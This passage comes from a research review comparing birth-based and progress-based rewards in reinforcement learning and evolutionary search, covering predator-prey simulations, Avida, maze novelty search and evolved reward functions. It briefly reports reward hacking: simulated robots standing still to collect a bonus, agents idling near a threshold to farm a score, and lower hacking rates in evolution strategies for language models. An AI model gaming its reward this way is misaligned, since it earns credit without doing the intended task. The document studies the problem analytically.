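Rosseau and colleagues haven't yet tested these three formulas. Their experiments use a simpler inclusive reward, in which an agent receives its own payoff plus the payoffs of others, each multiplied by kinship. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player can pay a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. A selfish player never pays. With the inclusive reward, cooperating with a player of kinship k changes an agent's reward by kb − c, so it pays when

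kb > c

Biologists know this as Hamilton's rule, which predicts when natural selection favours helping a relative. If helping adds twice as much to the relative's reproduction as it takes from the agent's own, the agent should help anyone who shares more than half its genes.

In the first experiment, 64 agents each had a different combination of six genes. Each agent could recognise its opponents but not see their genes, and learned separately how to treat each one. Agents began to cooperate at about the degree of kinship that Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the inclusive reward, all the agents learned to defect.

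In the second experiment, the agents couldn't tell their opponents apart. They belonged to eight groups of eight clones, with more links within groups than between them. They cooperated more when they had few links to other groups and when the benefit was large compared with the cost. Some agents cooperated even without the inclusive reward, but fewer did.

The match with Hamilton's rule is reassuring but not surprising, since the rule follows from the reward by arithmetic. The experiment shows that simple learners can find the action with the highest reward. It doesn't show whether they could learn from births, because these agents never eat, breed or die, and with the discount factor set to 0, only the immediate reward counted. The experiment also didn't include a progress reward for comparison.

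Rosseau and colleagues plan to build the richer world by adapting Neural MMO, a video-game environment in which agents gather food and water and fight each other. Agents would lose one health point per step and could choose to reproduce, giving a quarter of their health and resources to the child. They predict that alliances would shift as food became scarce. An agent that shared 60 per cent of its genes with each of two others might cooperate with both, even while those two, which shared only 20 per cent with each other, fought.

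### Predators and prey rewarded only for breeding

*PredPreyGrass* (HBP1969, 2026) is an independent project that uses a plain birth reward. Predators and prey move around a grid, where prey eat grass and predators eat prey. Under the rules in *Predator, Prey, Grass project*, moving uses energy and eating restores it. Agents starve when their energy reaches zero, and they reproduce without a mate when it rises above a threshold. In the basic version, an agent receives a reward only for reproducing, not for eating or staying alive.

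*Rewards in PredPreyGrass MARL* reports that the agents still learn to move and eat, because otherwise they starve before they can breed. It also reports that predators chase prey, prey avoid predators, and both cooperation and competition occur.

How hard it is to learn from a birth reward depends strongly on the rules of the world, and the rules here make it easier than it sounds. Breeding is automatic, so the agents only have to learn how to move. Once an agent has nearly enough energy to breed, its next meal can bring a reward at once. Stored energy also preserves progress between meals. The novice forager needed about a million attempts for its first birth because one wrong choice sent it back to the start. If it could keep the food it found by luck, it would need about 128 attempts even with a birth reward, ignoring the energy it uses while searching.

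All the predators also share one neural network, and all the prey share another, so a single birth can improve the behaviour of the whole species. The clones in Abrantes and colleagues' simulation similarly shared one network per family. An agent that dies without offspring has still contributed its experience to a shared network, unlike the solitary forager, whose learning is lost when it dies.

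### A reward of 10 instead of 1

The size of the birth reward seems to have made a large difference to whether populations survived. *Rewards scaling in PredPreyGrass MARL* compares agents trained with a reward of 1 per birth to agents trained with a reward of 10, with everything else the same. In tests under identical conditions, the populations trained with a reward of 1 often collapsed, while those trained with 10 lasted and their agents survived much longer on average.

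Multiplying every reward by ten can't change which behaviour is best, so the difference must come from the learning process. The author suggests that a rare reward of 1 is hard to distinguish from the random variation between episodes. The author adds that PPO, the algorithm the agents learn with, usually normalises and clips rewards, so that small ones produce only tiny corrections.

That can't be the whole explanation, because normalising a reward would cancel a constant factor of ten. PPO's objective often includes a bonus for varied behaviour, whose size doesn't depend on the reward. If the program doesn't normalise, a reward of 1 may be too small to outweigh that bonus. The write-up doesn't include separate tests of these possibilities. A progress reward can be too small for the same reasons, so the result is more a warning about reward scale than an argument against rewarding births.

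All of this comes from one author's own account, which describes the outcomes in general terms and omits the number of runs per condition. It also reports no test of a food reward in the same world, although the program allows one. Because breeding there is automatic, a food reward might well have produced as many births as a reward for reproduction.

### Comparisons that leave out births

Direct comparisons between birth rewards and progress rewards are hard to find. Many predator-prey simulations don't reward births. *Aquarium* (2024), for instance, rewards predators for catching prey, rewards prey for each step they survive, and penalizes prey when they are caught.

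Two master's theses from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden did compare rewards within one world, but both compared one kind of progress reward with another. Palak (2026), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem*, simulated sheep and wolves that needed both food and water. One reward gave an agent 1 for every step it survived. The other depended on its levels of energy and water, each measured as a share of the maximum. For a level x, the agent received

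2(x/0.8) − (x/0.8)² if x is at most 0.8, and 1 if it is higher

This reward rises fastest when the agent most needs energy. Going from 20 to 40 per cent of full energy adds 0.31 to the reward per step, while going from 60 to 80 per cent adds only 0.06. The reward resembles the forager's store reward, except that the agent gets no more reward for filling its store beyond 80 per cent.

Palak trained five models with each reward and tested each saved version five times, scoring it by the number of steps for which both species survived, up to 4,000. Agents rewarded for energy and water seemed to learn faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant by either of two measures (p = 0.083 and p = 0.376). With only five models per reward, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The treatment of deaths during training mattered more, as agents learned significantly faster when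 dead ones reappeared elsewhere on the map than when they stayed in the training run as inactive agents (p = 0.036 and p = 0.012).

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Three-Species Predator-Prey Ecosystem* (Karlsson, 2021) compared a reward for eating and a penalty for dying with a more elaborate reward based on "happiness". An agent's happiness falls as its internal state moves away from the ideal, rises with the smell of food and falls with the smell of a predator. The reward at each step is the change in happiness. Karlsson tested both rewards in three environments with different numbers of predators, and agents given the happiness reward lived longer on average in some of them.

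Neither score measures reproductive success. Longer lives can come with fewer offspring, as in Abrantes and colleagues' fourth stage, when the population grew while the average lifespan fell. Coexistence can also conflict with individual agents' reproductive success. A wolf that breeds very fast has high fitness if fitness is measured by number of offspring, but if its descendants eat all the sheep, Palak's simulation ends and the score is low.

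Automatic breeding hides the main weakness of a food reward, so a clearer test would need a world in which agents decide whether to breed. Rosseau and colleagues plan a version of Neural MMO that would allow this, but the three rewards they intend to compare all count living genes, and none rewards food.

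## Does evolutionary search do better with graded scores?

In an evolutionary algorithm, agents don't have to learn during their lives. The program gives each whole life one score, picks high scorers as parents, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of them. The designer still has to choose whether to count births or grade the steps that lead to them.

Delay is much less of a problem for evolutionary search. The score counts late births in full, and the program needn't work out which act led to a birth, because parents pass on their whole way of behaving. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative differences between evolutionary strategies and reinforcement learning methods*, say that evolutionary algorithms therefore cope with long delays that reinforcement learning struggles with. But both kinds of algorithm get stuck when the chance of any reward is too small. In evolutionary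 search, if every life scores zero, selection can only pick parents at random.

Suppose foragers inherit the 20 two-way choices they make to fill their store, and the program starts with 150 random foragers. The chance that even one of them has all 20 right is about 1 in 7,000, so a score that counts births will almost certainly be zero for everyone. If the score counts food instead, four or five foragers will probably find at least one item, and the program can breed from those.

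Potential-based shaping, correctly applied, can't help selection, because it doesn't change the differences between lifetime reward totals. A graded score helps only if it changes how some lives compare, even if only by breaking ties between foragers without offspring.

### Rewarding the simpler steps

The clearest evidence that graded scores help evolutionary search comes from computer programs that copy themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) let such programs mutate and compete in a system called Avida. Each program needed energy to carry out its instructions, including the ones that copied it, so programs with more energy reproduced faster. A program could earn extra energy by computing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they match. Computing EQU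 multiplied a program's energy supply by 32, while the simplest functions doubled it.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance (p = 0.076), and no single simpler function was essential. But when organisms earned no energy for any simpler function, selection didn't preserve the pieces from which EQU could be built.

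Lenski and colleagues set up the world so that each function led to faster reproduction, rather than selecting programs by a separate score for logic. The simpler functions therefore weren't proxies in the usual sense, and reproduction itself reflected progress. The predators and prey that bred automatically after eating enough had a similar advantage.

Some lineages lost fitness just before they evolved EQU, however. In one population, a mutation cut a program's fitness by more than half, and the next mutation in its line of descent produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation that had occurred one step earlier. A search that always rejected the lower scorer would have discarded these ancestors.

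### A task that no population solved

Graded scores did much worse in *Sooner than Expected* (Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann, 2016). An agent moves along a row of cells whose quality rises from about −1 at one end to about 1 at the other. Its task, which a few lines of code can do, is to climb until the quality passes an upper threshold, then descend until the quality passes a lower one, and repeat.

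Schmickl and colleagues tried to evolve two kinds of small neural network for the task, with 150 agents per generation, 300 generations and 30 runs per setting. They compared four scores. One of these, the position score, was the quality of the agent's cell, with the sign reversed while the agent was supposed to be descending.

| Points per correct switch | Points for position | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
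| 1 | None | Fixed movements that largely ignored the surroundings |
| None | 1 × position score at every step | Waiting just short of a threshold |
| 100 | 0.01 × position score at the last step | One correct switch but no switch back, or rapid zigzags |
| 100 | 0.01 × position score at every step | Almost the same as in the row above |

None of the four scores produced the intended behaviour, so the experiment can't show which is best for easier or harder tasks.

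With the position score alone, the evolved agents scored significantly higher than a handwritten program that did the task perfectly. An agent that switches goals at the top is then in the worst place for its new goal, so it loses about as many points in the first half of each crossing as it gains in the second. An agent that stops just before the threshold collects nearly the maximum score at every step. The forager's store reward has the same fault, since breeding empties the store.

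The mixed scores removed the incentive to wait, but they may have given too little weight to position. The program always kept the best agent, and otherwise chose parents in proportion to their scores. Among agents that had made one switch, the final position could raise the score only from 99.99 to 100.01, and so the chance of breeding by only 0.02 per cent. Even when position counted at every step, the largest possible advantage was about 5 per cent. This may be one reason the simpler networks got no further than one switch.

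Schmickl and colleagues suspect a different cause. The two movements are opposites, so changing the network to produce one may stop it from producing the other, and a mechanism for switching is useless until the network can do both. When they started from a hand-built network that already did the task with small delays, evolution removed the delays. The graded scores hadn't led evolution to a network like that.

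### Scores that lead into dead ends

A graded score can also mislead a search from the start. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when a population that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They evolved neural networks to steer a robot through two mazes, and scored each robot by how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the harder maze, the population had to evolve behaviours that left the robot much further from the goal than those dead ends before it could evolve one that reached it.

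They compared this score with novelty search, which ignores the goal. A robot's novelty is the average distance from where it stops to the nearest stopping points of other robots, including some from earlier generations. As a control, they gave robots random scores. They ran each method 40 times per maze and tested up to 250,000 robots in each run.

| Basis for choosing parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
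|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the hard maze, the graded score was no better than chance. Even in the medium maze, it took about 56,000 tests on average to find a solution, compared with 18,000 for novelty. A lack of variety in the population doesn't obviously explain this, because the algorithm protected unusual networks from competition in every condition.

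The score failed because it measured progress by straight-line distance to the goal. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) notes that this distance takes no account of walls. If Lehman and Stanley had scored robots by the length of the remaining route, a robot that stopped in a dead end would have been scored as far from the goal. The maze result is therefore evidence against a badly chosen graded score, and a designer who knows the route can choose a better one.

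Lehman and Stanley reply that nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that the more ambitious the goal, the less a score based on it reveals about how to reach it. Their second experiment fits this argument better than the maze does. They evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, scoring it either by the distance it walked or by the novelty of its path. Early robots fall over, and one that starts to swing its legs usefully may fall sooner than one that lunges forward. Over 50 runs, robots selected for novelty walked an average of 4.04 metres, and those selected for distance walked 2.88 metres. The best robots in each group walked 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively.

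### When novelty fails too

Novelty search works poorly when there are too many ways to be new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could score well by wandering to new places outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Its success also depends on how novelty is measured. When Lehman and Stanley put the walls back but described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in quite different places could look alike, and novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search also doesn't try to improve a solution once it has found one.

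*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) challenges the idea that a designer has to give up the goal. It splits the maze score into parts, such as the progress made in each quarter of the maze. The parts add up to the original score, but a method called lexicase selection never adds them. It picks each parent by going through the parts in random order and keeping only the agents that did best on each. An agent that does very well in one quarter can therefore become a parent even if it ends up far from the goal. Results improved as the number of parts increased, and with 16 or 64 parts the method beat MAP-Elites, a well-known algorithm that keeps the best agent found for each type of behaviour.

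A designer could treat the forager the same way, by selecting some parents for food, some for safety and some for births. Then a forager that had bred and emptied its store would not lose every comparison with one that had saved its energy.

### The same bonus with opposite effects

Milano and Nolfi tested a progress reward directly. They used an evolutionary algorithm, OpenAI-ES, which makes many randomly altered copies of one neural network, scores each over whole episodes, and moves the network's weights towards the alterations that scored well. They compared it mainly with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected.

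The task was to make simulated robots walk. The basic reward depended on progress towards a destination, and the standard version added a bonus for staying upright. On two robots, Hopper and Walker2D, OpenAI-ES learned to walk without the bonus. With it, the robots stood still and collected the bonus. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, did better with the bonus, and its robots fell after a few steps without it. Of two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, TD3 also benefited from the bonus, while SAC did about equally well on average with and without it.

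Milano and Nolfi think the difference probably comes from how the algorithms explore. PPO varies the robot's actions at random while it is moving, so the robot has to learn to balance despite this randomness. OpenAI-ES varies the network before the episode starts and then lets it act almost without randomness. In a harder walking task, all four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus, and adding it reduced the distance covered in every case. Overall, the bonus helped only when agents couldn't learn to walk without it.

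The algorithms also handled delay and luck differently. In the video game Venture, where rewards come long after the actions that earn them, OpenAI-ES averaged 1,150 points and PPO averaged 68. In a simulated volleyball game, PPO quickly learned to play well, while OpenAI-ES failed because the random opening throw had a large effect on the score. PPO can allow for an unlucky throw by comparing the result with its prediction for that position. OpenAI-ES succeeded only when each random throw was followed by its mirror image, so that luck affected both sides equally.

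Births are delayed and subject to luck, so neither algorithm has a clear advantage with a birth reward. A designer who selects foragers by births could reduce the effect of luck by testing competing foragers in identical worlds. Milano and Nolfi improved OpenAI-ES similarly by giving each pair of opposite alterations the same starting conditions.

### Language models scored on the final answer

More recent work applies evolution strategies to language models with billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded each response as a whole, with no credit for individual steps. With only 30 altered copies of the model per round, the evolution strategy did better on all seven models than two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO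 (which compares several answers to the same question). On one model with three billion weights, it raised accuracy from 10 to 60.5 per cent, while the best reinforcement-learning result was 32.5 per cent. These results suggest that evolution strategies can work without step-by-step rewards even in large networks, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether such rewards would have helped.

They also report less reward hacking, meaning high reward earned in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. Their explanation is that an evolution strategy maximises the average score of many slightly different models, so a trick that works for only one exact set of weights adds little to the average. Averaging doesn't protect against tricks that are easy to perform. For example, OpenAI-ES found that a robot could earn reward by standing still, which works with many slightly different sets of weights.

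### What carries over to trained agents

A trained agent may have the same need for differences as an evolving population. The formulas in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) show that both an evolution strategy and GRPO begin by calculating

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The group is a set of altered networks in the evolution strategy and a set of answers to one question in GRPO. If all the answers fail, they get the same score, so none differs from the average and GRPO has nothing to learn from. A graded score would help by distinguishing better failures from worse ones, just as counting food distinguishes between foragers when none of them has had offspring.

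The warning about dead ends also applies to trained agents. With potential-based shaping, reaching the goal would remain the best behaviour in the maze, but a potential based on straight-line distance would still reward an agent early in training for entering a dead end. The lava experiment described earlier also favoured a potential based on the actual route.

Evolutionary search's tolerance of delayed rewards doesn't easily carry over to reinforcement learning. OpenAI-ES trained two robots to walk without a bonus for staying upright, but PPO failed with the same reward. So if a population evolves successfully when scored only on births, that is weak evidence that a reinforcement learning agent could learn without a reward for progress.

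## Which rewards evolve when selection shapes them?

Evolution gave humans their taste for food and sex, and several researchers have tried to repeat the process in simulations. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, with small random changes, and learns from that reward during its life. Singh and colleagues had to test every candidate reward themselves, but in these simulations a reward that leads to few offspring disappears along with the agents that carry it.

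### An inborn judge

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was their only feedback. Their agents live on a grid with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network determines where the agent moves, and its inherited weights change as the agent learns. The evaluation network takes the same input and outputs a number, E, that rates how good the agent's situation is. Its weights are also inherited, but they stay fixed for life.

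After every step, the agent compares the new evaluation with the previous one:

r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

A positive r makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action in the same situation, and a negative r makes it less likely to.

The reward is the change in the agent's evaluation, which has the same form as the added reward in potential-based shaping, with γ set to 1 and the evaluation as the potential. But here the agent receives no other reward, so if it added up these changes over a long life, nearly all of them would cancel. It learns only because it reacts to each change separately. Since the agent never looks more than one step ahead, the evaluation network has to act as a value function.

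Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them. But Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the original study reported no statistical tests and few of its settings. They rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of population. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

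| Population | Average survival in steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Neither (fixed networks) | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The combination again did best, but it lasted only 61 steps longer than learning alone. Agents in the learning-only populations inherit nothing from their parents, so selection can't have shaped their evaluation networks, yet these populations achieved about 70 per cent of the combination's improvement over random movement. We can't attribute the remaining 61 steps entirely to better rewards either, because selection also improves the starting weights of the action network.

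A trial of 2,000 steps may be too short for useful rewards to evolve. Changing the kind of learner made a bigger difference. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,277 steps on average.

### When selection stops checking the reward

Ackley and Littman also let one successful population run far past the usual time limit. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe two effects that appeared in this work over more than three million steps.

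The first is the Baldwin effect. Early agents had to learn that plants were worth approaching. Those born with some tendency to approach them had a head start, so selection favoured that tendency until the behaviour became largely inborn.

The second effect, shielding, follows from the first. Once agents do the right thing from birth, a bad evaluation network does them little harm. Selection then stops removing harmful mutations from that network, so the inherited reward can deteriorate while the population is still doing well. The population in the long simulation eventually died out.

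Shielding makes evolved rewards harder to interpret. A population can thrive even if its agents are rewarded for something useless or harmful, because its success depends on inborn behaviour. If conditions change and that behaviour stops working, the agents have to learn again, and they may learn the wrong thing from their reward.

### Rewards in a world without labels

The evaluation network in Ackley and Littman's world had a fairly easy task. As Batali and Grundy (1996) note in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined whether the agent reproduced or died. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether a useful reward could evolve when no input was so obviously connected to fitness.

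They also explain why some part of the reward has to be inborn. An agent could learn what to value, but it would need a standard for judging whether it was learning the right values. If it had to learn that standard too, it would need another to judge it by, and so on. At least one standard must therefore come from outside the agent's own learning.

Their worlds have 16 states and four actions. The agent sees each state only as a string of four binary digits, such as 0110. In the easiest world, each action flips one of the digits. A state with two 1s adds 1 to the agent's fitness, a state with three or four 1s subtracts 1, and the rest add nothing. The agent can't stay in a good state, because every action changes a digit. Its best strategy is to alternate between states with one 1 and states with two, which gives an average of 0.5 per step. Random flipping gives about 0.06.

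In a harder world, the four actions add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, and fitness depends on the remainder when that number is divided by 3. The best strategy is simply to reach a good state, such as 2, and keep adding 0. But a neural network whose only input is the number's binary digits has trouble identifying the good states.

Batali and Grundy compared agents whose behaviour was entirely inborn with agents that learned from an evolved evaluation, which they call a motivation system. The learners did better in some worlds but not in others. Where they did better, behaviour that early generations had to learn became increasingly inborn.

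Motivation systems that evolved successfully gave fairly accurate evaluations of how actions affected fitness. But they also contained systematic distortions, many of which made good behaviour more likely. Some distortions exploited regularities in the world, some made its important features easier to learn, and some built in a good strategy.

Fitness in these worlds depends only on the state, which the agent can see, so the reward could in principle have been identical to fitness. Selection produced a different reward that often worked better, much as the theory of optimal rewards predicts. We learn less from this result about sparse rewards such as births, because these agents gained or lost fitness in most states (11 of the 16 in the easiest world).

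### A taste for food and a taste for moving

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, built a world in which no program ranks the agents or picks parents. Each agent lives, breeds and dies according to its own age and energy. An item of food adds one unit of energy, and an agent must eat at least once every 500 to 1,000 steps to keep its energy from falling. With no energy left, it has about a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step. Its chance of giving birth rises with its energy, up to a limit of 1 in 2,500 per step. The child receives 40 per cent of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of its reward function:

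reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × strength of movement

The two weights, w_food and w_act, start at random values in the first generation. They change only through mutation at birth, so an agent learns from the same reward all its life.

Kanagawa and Doya expected the reward for food (w_food) to become positive, like the pleasure of eating, and the reward for movement (w_act) to become negative, like fatigue. The reward for food did become positive, but the reward for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. They found the second group surprising because an agent that enjoys moving can waste energy when it looks for food.

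One possible reason is exploration. A newborn that likes to move will find food sooner than one that sits still, and it receives the movement reward before it has eaten. But the positive values could also be partly due to chance. Kanagawa and Doya drew mutations from a distribution that occasionally produces very large changes, so a weight that hardly affects reproduction can end up far from zero.

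The evolved rewards also depended on the food supply. When food was very plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because even poor foragers had enough energy to breed. When food was scarcer or occasionally moved to a new place, the evolved reward for movement was smaller.

In further experiments, the researchers added a poor food worth 0.2 units of energy or a poisonous one that took away 0.4. Agents could tell these apart from normal food, and each had its own weight in the reward function. The weight for normal food was stable over time, but the weights for poor and poisonous food were not. Selection seems to control a reward closely only when getting it wrong greatly reduces the number of offspring, and the weights for poor and poisonous food may have had too little effect on that number.

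### Parents that revise the reward

An agent in these simulations can't change its own reward, so a population needs many generations to lose an outdated one. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tests a quicker method called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation).

Bailey's agents, called Ents, live in a simulated physical world where plants grow using light. Their reward function has several parts, each with its own coefficient. An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each part will bring over time. When it becomes a parent, it updates both from its own experience and passes on the updated values.

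With the Baldwin effect, learning changes which genes are useful, but what a parent learns doesn't alter the genes it passes on. RULE's inheritance is closer to a parent teaching its children what to want. A change in the world can therefore affect the reward after a single generation, without waiting for a helpful mutation.

Bailey tested whether the population could adapt when its original reward became a poor guide to survival. In one test, the Ents at first received a reward for behaviour that harmed them in the long run. Over time, without anyone adjusting the reward from outside, they revised it and abandoned the behaviour. They also strengthened the reward for a beneficial behaviour and responded appropriately to new items in their world.

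The result shows that a population can correct a bad progress reward without being given a measure of fitness. But Bailey had to design the rule parents use to revise the reward, and that rule doesn't evolve. A different rule might preserve a harmful reward or abandon a useful one.

Bailey also considers giving a large reward for each surviving offspring, but objects that this reward would be too sparse. As Bailey (2024) explains in a preprint with the same title, two Ents reproduce by touching rather than through a separate action, and at least one must be ready to reproduce, which requires enough size and stored energy. An Ent must therefore feed itself, grow and meet another Ent. A newborn starts with enough energy for about ten seconds, or 5 per cent of the maximum lifespan, so offspring can easily die before they count as survivors.

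Bailey also objects that any fixed goal chosen by the designer may become unsuitable when conditions change. This applies less to a reward for surviving offspring than to a reward for eating a particular food, because a lineage needs surviving offspring under any conditions.

### Programs that compute a reward

Researchers can also evolve rewards for a goal they choose, selecting by a score instead of by reproduction. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming, which mutates computer programs and keeps those that do well. Each program calculated the reward for an agent in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world of Singh and colleagues. A program's fitness was the number of steps on which its agent wasn't hungry.

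Niekum gave the programs the same two facts that Singh and colleagues had used, the agent's hunger and thirst. The best evolved reward produced higher fitness than both the fitness-based reward and the best reward from Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, which had tried only certain fixed values. Evolution could also produce values in between.

When the programs could also use the agent's position, evolution had far more possibilities to search. Progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but evolution then found a slightly better reward. Niekum also added two or four meaningless random numbers to the inputs, and evolution soon produced programs that ignored them. This is encouraging for designers who don't know in advance which facts a reward should depend on.

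Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) write in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* that such a search may be especially useful when the agent could face any of several environments, when the environment changes over time, or when the agent has only a short life. W. Langdon's catalogue notes on the paper describe the evolved reward's advantage over the ordinary one as slight, although statistically significant, in an unchanging world, and larger when the world changed or lives were short. Agents in those cases had less time to learn from the ordinary reward.

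### Eight rewards for Pong

In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) used a set of reward functions small enough to check every one. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The researchers divided the screen into three areas: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each reward function assigned 0 or 1 to each area, and the agent received that value at every step the ball was there, so there were eight possible functions.

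They wanted to find the best reward for each of three goals: winning points, losing points and keeping the ball in play. They began with three random reward functions and trained a separate neural network on each. After every further million steps of training, they tested the agents, removed the worst reward for each goal and added new ones until they had tried all eight reward functions. For comparison, they also trained agents on handwritten rewards based on the score. These were the results after nine million steps.

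| Reward | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 while the ball is behind the opponent (evolved for winning) | 505 | 385 | 112 |
| 1 for each point won (handwritten) | 482 | 289 | 129 |
| 1 unless the ball is behind the agent (evolved for keeping the ball in play) | 161 | 286 | 223 |
| 1 while neither player scores (handwritten) | 83 | 559 | 156 |
| Always 0 (evolved for losing) | 0 | 1,374 | 73 |
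| None (the agent moves at random) | 65 | 975 | 96 |

The agent trained with the evolved reward for winning won 23 more points than the agent with the handwritten reward, but it also lost 96 more. It won 57 per cent of all points, compared with 63 per cent for the other agent. The goal counted only points won, so selection did not favour a better defence. Averaged over eight tests during training, the agent with the evolved reward even won fewer points, at 337 compared with 361. The study reports no repeated training runs, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

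The evolved reward for keeping the ball in play had a clearer advantage, averaging 187 steps per point compared with 155 for the handwritten reward. But a reward given only while the ball is between the paddles, which a designer might well have chosen, also averaged 187.

The two rewards for winning are very similar. Both reward the agent when the ball gets past its opponent, but the evolved one does so at every step while the ball is there, so the agent receives it more often. Muszyński and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the agent with the evolved reward had steadier results during training. The agent with the handwritten reward won no points in the test after three million steps, because it had got stuck with its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In later tests it often did better than the agent with the evolved reward. If it had been part of the selection process, it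 would have failed to reach the final round 39 per cent of the time. Selection after every million steps can therefore favour a reward that never does very badly over one that does better later. A lineage has the same problem, since it must survive every generation.

When selection favored losing, the agents evolved to have no reward. An agent that never learns to hit the ball loses nearly every point, and several other rewards did about as well because the agents learned nothing useful from them. In this case, we can infer almost nothing about the goal from the evolved reward.

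### Rewards that survive because agents can master them

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most elaborate of these systems, and it doesn't evaluate rewards against any outside goal. Every reward function is a short computer program. One language model, the Planner, examines the current population, chooses up to three parent rewards for each new one and describes the change to make. A second model, the Mutator, writes the new program. The system then trains an agent from scratch on that reward.

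The system tests every agent on every reward in the population. A reward survives if it meets two conditions:

- No other agent scores higher on the reward than the agent trained on it.
- That agent also scores higher than one that acts at random.

The first condition can remove a reward even if its own agent has learned it well. In a card game with no set goal, an agent trained on one arithmetic puzzle did better at several other puzzles than the agents trained on them. The rewards for those other puzzles disappeared, and the population became less varied until the Planner and Mutator produced new kinds of puzzle.

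Bolouri and colleagues tried the system on the card game and three simulated machines, with three runs in each. Cheetah, a two-legged machine built to run, learned to gallop backwards after the Planner requested a reward that would produce this gait. Other rewards made it crawl or jump on the spot.

To measure what the Planner contributed, they compared the full system with two simpler ones, one in which the Mutator altered surviving rewards without a plan and one in which it wrote each new reward without seeing any parents. They also tested whether the evolved behaviour was useful for ten new tasks in the card game. For each task, a new program spent 10,000 episodes learning to switch between 15 of the evolved agents. Its opponent was an agent trained on that task alone for 20,000 episodes.

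| System | Skill at own reward (0 to 1) | Variety of behaviour | Share of comparisons won on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.85 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Without the Planner | 0.82 | 0.22 | 53% |
| Without parents or Planner | 0.75 | 0.16 | 47% |

The figures for variety aren't strictly comparable, because each system measured its agents against its own set of rewards. The new tasks are a fairer test because all three systems were tested on the same ones. The differences on those tasks are uncertain, with only three runs, but they suggest that a varied set of rewards can produce skills that are useful for other tasks.

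The survival rule selects rewards that an agent can learn to obtain within the time allowed, whether or not they serve any other purpose. It would probably keep the forager's store reward, since an agent that fills its store and never breeds would score highest on it. It would discard a birth reward if the agent had no births during training, because that agent would score zero, the same as a random one. A birth reward could survive only if breeding were easy enough to learn in the time available.

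### Could selection have chosen a reward for births?

None of these studies directly tested whether selection favours rewarding births or rewarding progress. Kanagawa and Doya's reward formula has terms only for food and movement, not for births. The positive weight on food shows that agents had more offspring when they were rewarded for eating than when they weren't, but not whether they would have done better or worse with a birth reward. Niekum's agents and the Pong players didn't reproduce at all.

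The evaluation network in the rebuilt version of Ackley and Littman's world could hardly have rewarded births either. Its inputs cover nearby objects, the agent's health and energy, and whether the agent is in a tree, but not births. A birth also takes 50 units of energy from the parent, out of a maximum of 100. If the network's evaluation rises with energy, it drops when the agent breeds, and the agent may learn to avoid whatever it did just before. Kanagawa and Doya's reward avoids this problem because it counts food eaten rather than energy stored.

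The closest evidence comes from studies in which a fitness-based reward was possible, although none of them measured fitness by counting births. In the experiments by Niekum and by Batali and Grundy, evolution found rewards that differed from fitness and often worked better. In Pong, by contrast, the winning reward was close to the goal. Selection therefore doesn't always favor rewards that differ from the goal, but a fitness-based reward has no advantage just because it matches the measure used for selection.

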